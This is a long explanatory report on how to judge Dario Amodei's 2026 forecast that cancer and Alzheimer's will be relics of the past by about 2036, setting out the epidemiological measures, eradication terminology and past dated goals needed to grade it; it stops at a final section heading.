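# How to judge Dario Amodei's forecast that cancer and Alzheimer's will be relics of the past by about 2036

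## What Amodei said, and the terms needed to check it

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, forecast that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be relics of the past in less than a decade. He made the forecast in a video for people considering buying Anthropic's shares, and doctors objected within days. The facts that will settle the matter do not exist yet, but we can decide now which facts should count, before the results give each side a reason to prefer one measure over another. This report assesses only the claims about cancer and Alzheimer's.

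Cancer is a family of well over a hundred diseases in which some of the body's cells multiply without the usual limits and invade the tissue around them. In many of these diseases, the cells also spread to other organs. A childhood leukaemia and a pancreatic tumour both fit that description but have little else in common, including the patient's chances of survival. Alzheimer's disease destroys brain cells over many years and usually affects memory first. It is the most common cause of dementia, a loss of mental ability severe enough to impair daily life. Two proteins, amyloid and tau, build up abnormally in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, often long before symptoms appear. Researchers still dispute how that build-up does its damage.

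### The sentence and its deadline

Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November 2026 with a roadshow video, the pitch a company makes to investors before an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. The video is about 42 minutes long, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (TechSpot, 2026). *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage that drew attention, in which Amodei mentioned "things like cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness" and then said "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." The software developer Manton Reece transcribed the clip on his blog the same day. His version, in *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026), opens slightly differently but contains the same forecast.

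The best-supported date for the video is 10 November, which appears on Reece's transcription and on two of the three social media posts that TechSpot reproduced. TechSpot itself, writing on 12 November, said the video came out "yesterday", and a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), also gives 11 November. "Less than a decade" from 10 November means before 10 November 2036. Health agencies mostly count cases and deaths by calendar year, and the last full calendar year before the deadline is 2035.

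Amodei said "will be", and his "I think" sits next to the time span, so he was probably hedging the date rather than the outcome. He then said that "if we do this right", humanity can create "an age of miracles", and a generous listener could apply that condition to the four diseases too. Several journalists softened the forecast in a similar way. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) changed "will" to "could" and "relics of the past" to diseases that are no longer major unsolved challenges, and 凤凰网 also wrote that the diseases "may" become a thing of the past. A grader should use Amodei's spoken words, which are stronger than much of the coverage.

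They are also stronger than what Anthropic told the same investors in writing. In a letter that accompanied the share prospectus in October 2026, its seven co-founders wrote that AI could "bring cures for major diseases within reach", as Constantin reports. *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes the fuller passage, in which the founders expect AI to speed up biology and medicine, "potentially curing diseases that have plagued humanity for millennia". Their examples are cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases, but not mental illness. The passage presents cures as a possibility and gives no date, whereas the video gave investors a prediction with a deadline.

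### The essay behind the forecast

Amodei had made the longer version of this argument two years earlier, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay starts from what he calls "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at once. He argued that a small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for perhaps more than half of all progress in biology, and that powerful AI could speed up such discoveries at least tenfold. Biologists would then make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". He did not expect all that progress in a single year, because experiments on cells, animals and people take time that intelligence cannot remove.

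The five to ten years begin when powerful AI arrives. In 2024, Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer. After his list of medical advances, he asked readers to imagine all of them achieved "7-12 years from now", which he described as in line with an aggressive AI timeline. The two spans agree, because two years until 2026 plus five to ten years of accelerated science makes seven to twelve. Counted from October 2024, that window runs from October 2031 to October 2036, ending within weeks of the roadshow deadline.

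The date in the video is hardly new, but it no longer depends on when powerful AI arrives. In the essay, each year that powerful AI is delayed pushes the medical results back by a year, so if it arrived in 2029, the window would run from 2034 to 2039. The roadshow deadline is fixed at November 2036. This makes the later forecast harder to fulfil but much easier to grade, because nobody first has to decide whether and when a system counted as powerful AI.

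The goals shifted as well. In the essay, Amodei wrote of the "elimination of most cancer" and said that reductions "of 95% or more in both mortality and incidence seem possible." He added that cancer is probably the hardest disease on his list to destroy completely, and that some rare and difficult cancers might well persist. He thought there was a good chance that relatively simple measures could "eventually" prevent Alzheimer's once scientists understand what causes it, which he believed they did not yet. He was much less hopeful for people who already have the disease, since existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse".

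That last caveat matters a lot for a ten-year forecast. If prevention arrived in the early 2030s but nothing could repair a damaged brain, many people who fell ill before then would still be living with Alzheimer's in 2036. The essay allows for this outcome, but it is hard to reconcile with the phrase "relics of the past."

EconoTimes pointed out shortly after the video that Amodei had combined four different aims into one. In 2024 he had written only of better treatment for heart disease, and had thought that most mental illness could probably be cured. In the video he left out the condition about powerful AI, the exception for rare cancers and the distinction between preventing Alzheimer's and reversing it. He also left out the essay's general warnings that his list rested on no "rigorous methodology" and would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details". The essay described a world in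 which everything goes right. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, Amodei (2026) described the earlier essay as a picture of a civilisation "where the risks had been addressed".

Amodei wrote in the 2024 essay that he hoped any mention of disease would sound to today's children, when they grow up, as scurvy, smallpox or bubonic plague sounds to people now. This is the closest the essay comes to the later phrase. It gives some idea of what he may mean by a relic, though the word could mean several things, which need to be considered separately. The hope also has a less definite date than the forecast, since a child born in 2024 will be only twelve in 2036.

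People often leave caveats out of investor videos, so it would be unfair to treat each omission as a change of mind. The essay is still the best evidence of what Amodei means, and it contains the only figures he has attached to the idea for cancer. A fair grader can use its thresholds to make the video's vague phrase more specific. But the date has to come from the video, because Amodei chose to drop the condition on his timeline when addressing people who were deciding whether to buy shares.

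### What he said before and after the video

Amodei had been making similar claims for some time. According to 凤凰网, he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI working with leading scientists might make medicine advance ten times as fast, help find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and double the human lifespan.

On Saturday 15 August 2026, Amodei wrote on the social network X that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He said the statement that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that "most people think it is deceptive". He wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer". Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, noted that he wrote this weeks before the expected share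 sale. The post fixes the starting point for judging his forecast, because he acknowledged that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises. He therefore cannot later count successes from before August 2026 towards the forecast.

Amodei made another prediction later that month. On 28 August, The News International's *Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026) reported a post in which he said that AI could help to cure most human diseases within five to ten years. He repeated the claim on 23 September, after Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) gives the same time span. According to a Chinese account, 界面新闻's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026), Amodei said the goal might be within reach if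 AI is applied at every stage of biomedical research and development, a condition missing from the headlines. He also acknowledged that the goal sounds hard to achieve.

The five to ten years from September 2026 end in September 2036, so the outer limit hardly changed between that statement and the video, but the claim itself did. "Most diseases" allows for failure on any particular one, so a world that had cured hundreds of rare genetic disorders but still had lung cancer might satisfy it. In November Amodei named four diseases, including the one he had described as probably the hardest of all, and said "will" instead of "could".

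Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, at a valuation well above $1.5 trillion according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026). Singh's *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (2026) describes how, before the opening bell, Amodei talked about his father, who died of a disease for which a treatment came a few years too late. Amodei was more careful that day than in the video nine days earlier. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) quotes him as saying, "At this point, all we have are early results." He acknowledged that experiments and clinical trials "will still take time", though he expected AI to shorten them considerably. These remarks are compatible with a 2036 deadline, but he was not claiming to have a cure in hand.

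### Counting a disease

The result of checking any of these statements depends on what we count. Suppose a town has 100,000 people and a disease that mostly affects old people. In the first year, doctors find 480 new cases. Epidemiologists usually give **incidence**, the number of new cases in a population in a year, per 100,000 people, so here it is 480 per 100,000. In the same year, 180 people die of the disease. **Mortality** is 180 per 100,000, because it measures deaths as a share of the whole town, not just of the patients.

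**Prevalence** is the number of people living with the disease at a given time. If it stood at 3,000 when the year began, then after the 480 new cases, the 180 deaths and 200 recoveries, it would end the year at 3,100 (leaving aside patients who moved away or died of something else). If a new drug had halved the deaths to 90 without curing any more patients, prevalence would have ended the year at 3,190, higher because the drug worked. Incidence and mortality can also change separately. A treatment that cured every patient but prevented no cases would bring mortality close to zero while incidence stayed at 480. Amodei wrote of falls in both, so a cure alone would not meet his forecast.

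Age complicates all of these figures. Ten years later the town still has 100,000 people, but more of them are old, and the risk of falling ill has dropped by a fifth at every age.

| | Year 1 | Year 11 |
|---|---|---|
| People under 65 | 80,000 | 70,000 |
| People aged 65 and over | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| New cases per 1,000 people under 65 | 1 | 0.8 |
| New cases per 1,000 people aged 65 and over | 20 | 16 |
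| New cases in the town | 480 | 536 |
| Age-standardised rate per 100,000 (year 1 age mix) | 480 | 384 |

New cases rose by 12 per cent even though everyone's risk fell. To remove this distortion, statisticians calculate an **age-standardised rate** by applying each year's risks to the same mix of ages. If we use the mix from year 1, the year 11 risk of 0.8 per 1,000 among 80,000 younger people gives 64 cases, and the risk of 16 per 1,000 among 20,000 older people gives 320. The total of 384 is a fifth below the original 480.

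The choice of measure can decide whether the forecast passes. Suppose that by year 11 the risk had fallen at every age by 95 per cent, the figure in Amodei's essay. The age-standardised rate would be 24 per 100,000, a fall of exactly 95 per cent, but the older town would record about 34 new cases, a fall of 93 per cent. If the threshold were 95 per cent, the forecast would pass when graded by the age-standardised rate and fail when graded by the number of new cases.

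Forecasters avoid such quarrels by writing **resolution criteria**, rules fixed in advance that specify which facts, from which source and by which date, make a forecast right or wrong. For the invented town, one rule might be that the forecast is correct if the town's disease register shows an incidence of 24 per 100,000 or less for the calendar year 2035, age-standardised to the year 1 age mix.

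Amodei's sentence of 10 November names the diseases and the deadline, but not the measure, the threshold, the data source or the place. It could refer to the United States, rich countries or the whole world. In his essay, he gave two measures for cancer and a figure of 95 per cent, but did not say which year to count the fall from. He gave no figure for Alzheimer's.

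## Five meanings of "relics of the past"

People call something a relic of the past when it has disappeared, or when it survives but hardly matters any more, like the steam locomotive. For a disease, the phrase could mean at least five things, which the table below orders by how much illness would remain in the population.

| Reading | What we would see for cancer | What we would see for Alzheimer's |
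|---|---|---|
| Curable | Treatments exist that permanently rid most of the patients who receive them of cancer, even after it has spread | A treatment exists that stops the disease and restores memory and daily abilities in most of the patients who receive it |
| Controlled | Most patients live with cancer for years and die of something else | Most patients stay at a mild stage for the rest of their lives |
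| Far less deadly | Mortality falls by a large fraction fixed in advance, such as the 95 per cent in Amodei's essay | Mortality falls by a fraction fixed in advance (the essay gives none) |
| Rare | Prevention brings incidence down to a small fraction of today's level | Few people develop the disease, even in their eighties |
| Almost gone | Scattered cases remain, and most doctors never see one | Scattered cases remain, and few people are still living with the disease from earlier years |

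### From curable to almost gone

A cure comes at the bottom because "curable" describes what medicine can do, while the other four readings describe what happens to people. Suppose 100,000 people in a country develop cancer each year and 40,000 die of it. A new treatment prevents eight in ten deaths among the patients who receive it, but it is so expensive that only a quarter of patients do. Cancer is now curable, yet deaths fall only to 32,000, and most patients face the same odds as before. Something similar happened with hepatitis C for a period after an effective cure arrived. An Alzheimer's cure that required repeated brain scans and hospital visits could also fail to reach most patients.

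Now suppose that every patient gets a treatment that turns cancer into a long-term illness, and only one in ten eventually dies of it. The country's cancer deaths would fall by 75 per cent, to about 10,000 a year. That is well short of a 95 per cent fall, though most people would say that doctors had cancer under control. The shortfall could be larger for Alzheimer's, because a drug that keeps newly diagnosed people at a mild stage may do nothing for those already severely ill when it arrives, and they would go on dying for years.

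A fall in cancer deaths to 2,000 through better treatment would meet the 95 per cent threshold, but 100,000 people a year would still be diagnosed and go through treatment. Deaths are an even weaker guide to the harm Alzheimer's does. They could fall steeply if better care kept patients alive until something else killed them, even if just as many people lost their memories.

Finally, suppose prevention cuts new cancer cases by 95 per cent. Cancer is then rare, but 5,000 people a year still develop it, and the country still needs cancer specialists. People who developed Alzheimer's before it could be prevented would still need care.

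A disease can also skip some of these stages. If scientists learned to prevent Alzheimer's but not to repair a damaged brain, the disease could become rare without becoming curable. A grader has to check each reading separately, because a disease can meet a strong one without meeting all the weaker ones.

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, is the best-known example of control without a cure. Antiretroviral drugs stop the virus from multiplying, and people who start them early and keep taking them can expect to live about as long as anyone else. But the virus survives in some of the body's resting cells and usually returns within weeks if treatment stops. People who cannot get the drugs still die of AIDS. Hardly anyone would call HIV a relic, and in his 2024 essay Amodei listed AIDS with malaria and parasitic worms as diseases the world had yet to eradicate.

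### Control, elimination and eradication

Public health specialists have stricter terms for some of these situations. In *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, Dowdle set out definitions from an international workshop held in March 1997. **Control** means reducing a disease to "a locally acceptable level" through deliberate efforts that have to continue, as with diarrhoeal disease. **Elimination** means reducing new cases to zero in a defined area, again with continued effort, as some countries have done with tetanus in newborn babies. **Eradication** means permanently reducing an infection to zero worldwide, so that no further effort is needed, as with smallpox. **Extinction**, a further stage for which Dowdle gave no example, means the germ no longer exists even in a laboratory.

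Dowdle wrote that control and elimination apply to non-infectious diseases as well. He did not say this of eradication, and it is easy to see why. Eradication works by breaking a chain of infection. Once nobody has smallpox, nobody can catch it, and the next generation is safe without vaccination. Almost all cancers, and Alzheimer's as far as anyone knows, arise within each person's own body, so there is no chain to break. Every generation would need protection again. (Some cancers are partial exceptions because an infection causes them, as the human papillomavirus does in nearly all cases of cervical cancer.)

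Few diseases can be eradicated, even among infections. A task force that assessed more than 80 infectious diseases in 1993 judged only six eradicable, according to Dowdle. The usual conditions include a way to interrupt transmission, a good enough test, and a germ that lives only in humans. Tetanus fails the last condition because it occurs in the natural environment, as the Association of Health Care Journalists' *how to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting* (2025) explains. Tetanus in newborns is a closer model for cancer than smallpox is, because its cause remains everywhere and a country can keep cases at zero only by protecting each new generation.

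Strict elimination would still be an extraordinary standard for cancer, since a single new case in the area would violate it. Health agencies often use the word more loosely to mean bringing a disease below a set threshold, which they call elimination "as a public health problem". In 1997 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed leprosy, river blindness and Chagas disease as candidates for elimination in this sense within ten years. Eight specialists, including Dowdle, met in Atlanta the following year. According to CDC's *Post-Conference Small Group Report*, they found this usage imprecise and suggested that the field consider dropping "elimination" altogether, partly because many languages do not distinguish it from eradication. They also wanted anyone who spoke of control to quantify it.

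By the strict definition, the 95 per cent fall that Amodei called the "elimination of most cancer" would be control, because cases would remain. He did give a number, as the Atlanta group recommended, and the fall would count as elimination in the looser sense if someone set the threshold in advance. TechSpot's headline, which said Amodei promised that AI would "eliminate" cancer and Alzheimer's, does not make clear which sense was meant.

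### Smallpox, scurvy and plague

The Atlanta group also conceded that "Words are defined by common usage". Amodei illustrated his own usage by comparing the future of disease to scurvy, smallpox and bubonic plague, but medicine has dealt with these three in quite different ways.

Smallpox is the simplest case. A worldwide vaccination campaign ended it in the 1970s, and nobody has caught it naturally since. The virus now exists only in laboratories.

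Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. A cheap supplement can cure it and a reasonable diet can prevent it, but it still occurs. French hospitals admitted 888 children with scurvy between January 2015 and November 2023, about 100 a year, and four of them died, according to *Scurvy incidence trend among children hospitalised in France, 2015–2023*. More than half of these cases came after the Covid pandemic began. In the United States, *The Troubling Rise of Scurvy* identified 265 cases among 19.4 million child hospital patients from 2016 to 2020. That is about 1.4 per 100,000, but the same article gives yearly rates of 8 to 27 per 100,000, so the rates need checking.

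Doctors nevertheless talk about scurvy as if it had gone. Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Scurvy Making a Comeback?* quotes Andrew Dermawan, one of the doctors who wrote up a case in Australia, as saying that they did not routinely test for it "because we thought we had eradicated scurvy". *Contemporary Scurvy in Vulnerable Populations in High-Income Countries*, a review of 25 studies covering 147 patients, notes that people in rich countries have traditionally considered the disease eradicated. By Dowdle's definition nobody could eradicate scurvy, because it is not an infection and returns whenever people go without vitamin C for long enough. In ordinary speech, even doctors may call a rare disease eradicated while a hundred children a year still go to hospital with it.

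Plague is an infection that people mostly catch from rodent fleas. The bubonic form kills 30 to 60 per cent of untreated patients, according to WHO Africa, but antibiotics work well if given early. Ten countries reported 3,847 suspected cases and 423 deaths between 2019 and 2025, according to WHO figures (2026) quoted in Sputnik's *世卫组织在过去6年确认6个国家出现人感染鼠疫病例* (2026). That is about 550 suspected cases a year, and 11 per cent of those patients died, although the disease is curable. Most of the cases were in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Madagascar. The United States has averaged about five cases a year since 2000, according to *Emergence, global dispersal, and local adaptations of Yersinia pestis* by Carcauzon, Laudisoit and colleagues (2026).

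Nobody expects to eradicate plague soon, because the bacterium also lives in wild animals. Carcauzon and colleagues cite a count of 351 mammal species that may help keep it circulating. On 13 October 2026, Madagascar's health ministry reported four confirmed and five suspected cases and was monitoring 200 contacts, according to Xinhua's *Madagascar reports 4 confirmed plague cases* (2026). Plague has also come back there after decades of control. *Opportunities and challenges for plague vector control in Madagascar* reports that cases stayed below 100 a year from 1954 to 1988, then rose to between 500 and 1,300 suspected cases a year from 1989 to 1995, partly because better tests found more of them. One good year, such as 2035, would therefore be weak evidence that a disease had permanently become a relic.

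A supporter of the forecast could take any of three standards from Amodei's comparison. The smallpox standard requires that there be no cases anywhere. The scurvy standard allows cases among people whom prevention has missed. The plague standard allows the cause to persist in nature and people to die where treatment comes too late, provided an effective treatment exists. Scurvy is probably the fairest model because it is the only one of the three that is not an infection.

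Plague sounds medieval to people in rich countries mainly because they never meet anyone who has it. With about 550 suspected cases a year worldwide, it is far rarer than cancer would be in the imaginary country above, which still had 5,000 new patients a year after a 95 per cent fall. All three of Amodei's examples are rare in rich countries, so even the plague standard, which looks the most lenient, gives little support to the argument that cancer will be a relic as soon as doctors can cure it.

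### What people mean by curing cancer

The public argument has mostly been about cures, a word Amodei did not use in the sentence about relics. Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, Germany's former health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Lauterbach was denying the weakest of the five readings. If he is right, most of the stronger ones are probably out of reach for cancer too, though prevention could still make Alzheimer's rare. Other coverage was more cautious. Even a modest contribution by AI to a cure might satisfy the headline of Ramesh (2026), *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*. The version in EconoTimes, in which the diseases would no longer be "major unsolved challenges for medicine", could come true before most patients had benefited.

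"Curing cancer" is ambiguous. In *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?*, an introduction to a podcast debate for the magazine The Argument, Demsas (2026) asks whether it means that the disease can never return, or that people who have had cancer survive five years as often as people who have not. The second is a statistical definition used by epidemiologists, and it does not require anyone to stop getting cancer. Demsas points out that finding more cancers early would bring a cure in this sense closer. Earlier detection would not by itself make cancer rare, and at first it would probably increase the number of diagnoses.

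Demsas's examples show how loosely advocates of AI use the word "cure". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that AI could help to "cure all disease". Greg Brockman of OpenAI shared a story that presented a dog as cured of cancer after its owner used ChatGPT while seeking a personalised vaccine. Demsas credits ChatGPT only with helping the owner to find people and techniques that extended the dog's life. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, made the more modest and precise claim that AI could help to turn most cancers into "manageable conditions". This is the controlled reading, in which cancer would be roughly where HIV is now for patients who can get treatment.

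### The charitable and the literal reading

Amodei probably did not mean that cancer would disappear from every country by 2036. He was speaking informally, and the phrase "things like cancer" does not suggest that he was choosing technical terms. In the essay he described some types of leukaemia as already "largely cured", although people still develop them, and he expected some rare cancers to persist. He also distinguished developing a cure from managing "to eradicate the disease from the world". He guessed that perhaps half of the health benefits of AI would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI.

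On a generous reading, a very large fall in cancer deaths would be enough, since people dread cancer mainly because it kills. If it rarely did, a patient in 2036 might reasonably call the cancer her grandparents feared a relic, even while being treated for a tumour.

Amodei's wording supports the literal reading. He said that the diseases would be relics, which is a stronger claim than saying their death tolls would be, and he did not use the weaker wording of the founders' letter. His own figure of 95 per cent covered new cases as well as deaths. He also cannot think that halving deaths is enough, because he had noted in the essay that deaths from heart disease had already fallen by more than half, but still said in the video that heart disease had yet to become a relic.

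Ordinary usage also counts against the two weakest readings. Appendicitis used to kill many of the people who had it, and surgeons now cure nearly all of them, but it is still common, so nobody calls it a relic of the past. Treatment can control HIV, and nobody calls it a relic either. But the literal reading does not require zero cases. Most people consider scurvy a relic even though children have been hospitalized with it in France, and they think the same of plague despite the outbreaks in Madagascar. The headline of PBS News' *The plague never went away* (2026) makes sense only if many readers assume that it did.

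This leaves "rare" and "almost gone" as natural meanings of the phrase. "Far less deadly" is a stretch that a charitable grader could accept for cancer, but not for Alzheimer's. People fear losing their memory and independence to Alzheimer's, often for years before they die, and that could continue even if deaths fell. The most generous standard that still fits the word "relic" would be that few people lose their independence to the disease any longer, either because prevention has made it rare or because treatment stops it at a stage that patients barely notice. Such a treatment would go well beyond the kind of control available for HIV, which requires patients to keep taking drugs to stay well. It would also have to reach people before the damage was done.

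The charitable reading is probably closer to what Amodei believes, but the literal one is fairer to the investors who heard him. Under either reading, the approval of a drug that cures most patients in a trial would not by itself make cancer or Alzheimer's a relic. Both also allow some cases to remain in 2036. They differ if cancer is still common but rarely fatal, which only the charitable reading would count as a success.

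## Earlier dated promises to end cancer and Alzheimer's, and how they were judged

In 2003 the head of the main US cancer research agency committed it to ending suffering and death from cancer by 2015, though people would still get the disease. That goal is much like the charitable reading of Amodei's forecast. Other American institutions have also set goals with deadlines for cancer and Alzheimer's. The table lists the best known, with the American Cancer Society's two targets on separate lines.

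| Goal | Measure and threshold | Baseline | Deadline | Result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Institute, 2003 | No suffering or death from cancer | None | 2015 | Missed | Nobody appointed |
| American Cancer Society, 1996 | Mortality down 50% | 1990 | 2015 | Down 26% | The society, from national data |
| American Cancer Society, 1998 | Incidence down 25% | 1992 | 2015 | Down 12.1% by 2013 | The society, from national data |
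| National Alzheimer's plan, 2012 | "Prevent and effectively treat" | None | 2025 | Missed | The health department that set it |
| Cancer Moonshot, 2022 | Age-standardised death rate down at least 50% | "Today's" rate | 2047 | Behind schedule in 2023 | Government researchers, so far |

### No suffering or death from cancer by 2015

Andrew von Eschenbach, then director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), announced on 11 February 2003 that the institute had set itself a deadline of 2015 to "eliminate the suffering and death due to cancer". The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Sets A Goal* (2003) printed his remarks, including "I did not say that we would eliminate cancer by 2015." In *2015* (Miller, 2003), an interview on the institute's website, he explained that doctors would eliminate many cancers and control the others, so that people could live with them as they do with diabetes or heart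 disease.

He gave no baseline, figure or data source, though he told his advisory board that the institute would work out measurable milestones. A literal goal of eliminating death needs no baseline, because the target is zero deaths. But in the interview he also spoke of eliminating "premature death" and of "reducing the burden of cancer". Any fall in deaths would reduce the burden, so a grader could have chosen almost any threshold for success.

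This made no difference, because the target was missed by so much. Nearly 600,000 Americans died of cancer in 2015. There was less evidence about suffering, but in a pilot study involving 17 US cancer centres, 62 per cent of patients said pain bothered them and 72 per cent said fatigue did, according to the American Cancer Society's *Progress Report* (2016).

Robert Cook-Deegan, a science historian, told The Cancer Letter at the start that ending the suffering would seem to require ending cancer itself, either by preventing all of it or by having fully effective treatments for every type. He feared the goal would invite "regret in 2016, when the historians of biomedical research look at the promise". Nearly three years after the announcement, von Eschenbach described the goal in more modest terms that were much easier to meet. He wrote in the National Cancer Institute's *A Glimpse of Things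 to Come* that it carried a commitment to "accelerate the pace of progress".

### Half the deaths and a quarter fewer cases by 2015

The American Cancer Society, a charity, had also chosen 2015 as its deadline, but it set numerical targets. In 1996 its board challenged the country to halve cancer mortality from its 1990 level, and two years later it added a 25 per cent cut in incidence from the 1992 level. *A midpoint assessment of the American Cancer Society challenge goal* (Sedjo, Byers and colleagues, 2007) checked progress on incidence using data from SEER, a network of US cancer registries. CancerNetwork's *ACS may miss its goal of decreasing ca incidence by 25%* reported that by 2004 incidence was falling by about 0.6 per cent a year, roughly half the pace needed, so the society knew eight years before the deadline that it would probably miss the target.

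The American Cancer Society published its evaluation of mortality, led by Tim Byers of the University of Colorado, in May 2016. The cancer death rate in 2015 was 26 per cent below the 1990 level (American Cancer Society, 2016). Among men, mortality had fallen by 45 per cent for lung cancer, 47 per cent for colorectal cancer and 53 per cent for prostate cancer. Among women, it had fallen by 39 per cent for breast cancer and 44 per cent for colorectal cancer, but only 8 per cent for lung cancer. For all other cancers combined, it had fallen by 13 per cent in men and 17 per cent in women. The evaluators wrote that the country had half achieved the goal and should see the glass as half full.

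The society was judging its own goal, and a stricter judge might have described the result less favourably. But anyone could look up the death rates and see that a 26 per cent fall was well short of the 50 per cent target. The country had still not reached the target in 2023, eight years after the deadline. The rate had fallen by 34 per cent since 1991, according to *Research*, part of the American Association for Cancer Research's progress report.

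Even a numerical target can be hard to judge promptly. The American Cancer Society also set separate targets for individual cancers, including a 40 per cent fall in colorectal cancer incidence by 2015. In December 2016, almost a year after the deadline, its latest figures were still for 2013. The trend pointed to a fall of 39.1 per cent by 2015, so the society could say only that the country might "possibly" have met the target. Even the 26 per cent figure for mortality rested on an estimate for 2015. If the result were close in 2035, graders of Amodei's forecast would also have to wait for later data.

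Prostate cancer incidence, by contrast, fell by 52.8 per cent, far more than the 15 per cent the society wanted, but much of that fall was the end of a surge in diagnoses. In the baseline year, 1992, doctors were using a new blood test to find huge numbers of cases that they would otherwise have found later or never. The society also called for a "measurable improvement" in the quality of life of all cancer survivors, but recorded the trend as unknown because nobody collected the national data.

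### Preventing and treating Alzheimer's by 2025

The US Department of Health and Human Services published its first *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* in May 2012. The plan's first goal was to "Prevent and Effectively Treat Alzheimer's Disease by 2025", but it gave no measure or baseline for that goal. "Effectively treat" might mean delaying the worst symptoms by a year, or it might mean something close to a cure.

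In HHS's *Research Subcommittee Recommendations*, the plan's own advisers asked for interim milestones, such as giving the public access by 2020 to treatments that significantly changed the course of the disease or greatly eased its symptoms. Petersen and Vradenburg (2013) asked again the following January for explicit milestones. For several years HHS published an appendix with targets and dates for some activities, but it dropped the appendix from the 2020 plan onwards. Officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the work was onerous and that few people seemed interested. In *National Alzheimer’s Project*, GAO also found that the last version of the appendix had mostly lacked measurable goals.

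HHS assessed its own progress in the *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), an update that it released in April 2026. It conceded that Alzheimer's "is not yet entirely preventable or treatable". It also celebrated two approved drugs that target amyloid, two blood tests that help with diagnosis, and the discovery of more than 80 genetic regions linked to the disease. The word "entirely" overstates the progress, since it suggests that the country could already prevent or treat almost all cases.

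HHS made a smaller but more important change of wording when its verdict described the 2012 goal as to "prevent or effectively treat" Alzheimer's. The original goal, which HHS had printed a page earlier, said "and" instead of "or". The two amyloid drugs slow the disease in some patients at an early stage, so a determined supporter could argue that they already met the reworded goal. Nobody could say the same of the original, because no one had found a way to prevent Alzheimer's. GAO used a third version, listing "curing Alzheimer's" among the project's long-term goals.

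HHS has since rewritten the goal. It announced a new version of the plan on 22 October 2026, less than three weeks before Amodei's video came out (HHS, 2026). *HHS Updates National Alzheimer Disease Plan to Prioritize Prevention* (Walters, 2026) reports that four goals have replaced the original six. The treatment goal is now to accelerate "discovery and innovation to prevent and treat" Alzheimer's and related dementias, and it no longer includes the word "effectively" or a deadline. *Approach for Updating National Plan 2026-2035* (Lamont and Okafor) describes how officials had prepared the rewrite as a plan for 2026 to 2035, so it covers almost the same years as Amodei's forecast.

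It is hard to fall short of a goal of accelerating discovery. HHS says it will measure progress and report on it in 2027, but it has not committed to measures that each have a figure and a date, as GAO recommended in June 2026. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with that recommendation.

### Halving cancer deaths by 2047

President Biden's slogan for his cancer programme, "end cancer as we know it", is about as vague as "relics of the past", but he attached a number to it. The White House's *President Biden Reignites Cancer Moonshot to End Cancer as We Know It* (2022) promised that the country would "cut today's age-adjusted death rate from cancer by at least 50 percent" over the next 25 years. (Age-adjusted means the same as age-standardised.) A second goal, improving the experience of patients and their families, had no number.

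The word "today's" leaves the baseline year slightly unclear. Biden spoke in February 2022, but NCI began its work on the goal with death rates from 2000 to 2019, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden’s Moonshot 2.0 goal*. If the rate falls by 2 per cent a year, using 2022 instead of 2019 as the baseline lowers the target by about 6 per cent. That could decide a close result, but it is a small uncertainty compared with the meaning of "effectively treat".

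The United States is probably not on course to halve its cancer death rate in 25 years, which would require a fall of about 2.7 per cent every year. The rate fell by 34 per cent between 1991 and 2023, or about 1.3 per cent a year, and another 25 years at that pace would lower it by only 28 per cent. That average somewhat understates the recent pace, because the decline had sped up. But Healio's *Cancer death rates ‘must decline faster’ to achieve Moonshot goal* (2023) reported an NCI-led analysis that found even the faster decline too slow to meet the goal. Progress was also uneven. Death rates from liver cancer had risen for decades and were falling by only 0.5 per cent a year between 2016 and 2019, according to the National Cancer Institute.

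In *Shooting for the Moon*, Canadian researchers Banik, Ruan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their own country. They estimated that existing measures could prevent around 30 per cent of cancer deaths by 2050, short of a goal of halving mortality.

In the month Biden left office, his officials were still working towards halving the cancer death rate by 2047. That month, the White House estimated in *The Biden Cancer Moonshot Ending Cancer as We Know It* (2025) that meeting the goal would avert more than four million deaths. Even if a later government abandons the programme, anyone will be able to check in 2047 whether the rate has halved, as long as the country still publishes its death rates.

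### Why some goals could be graded

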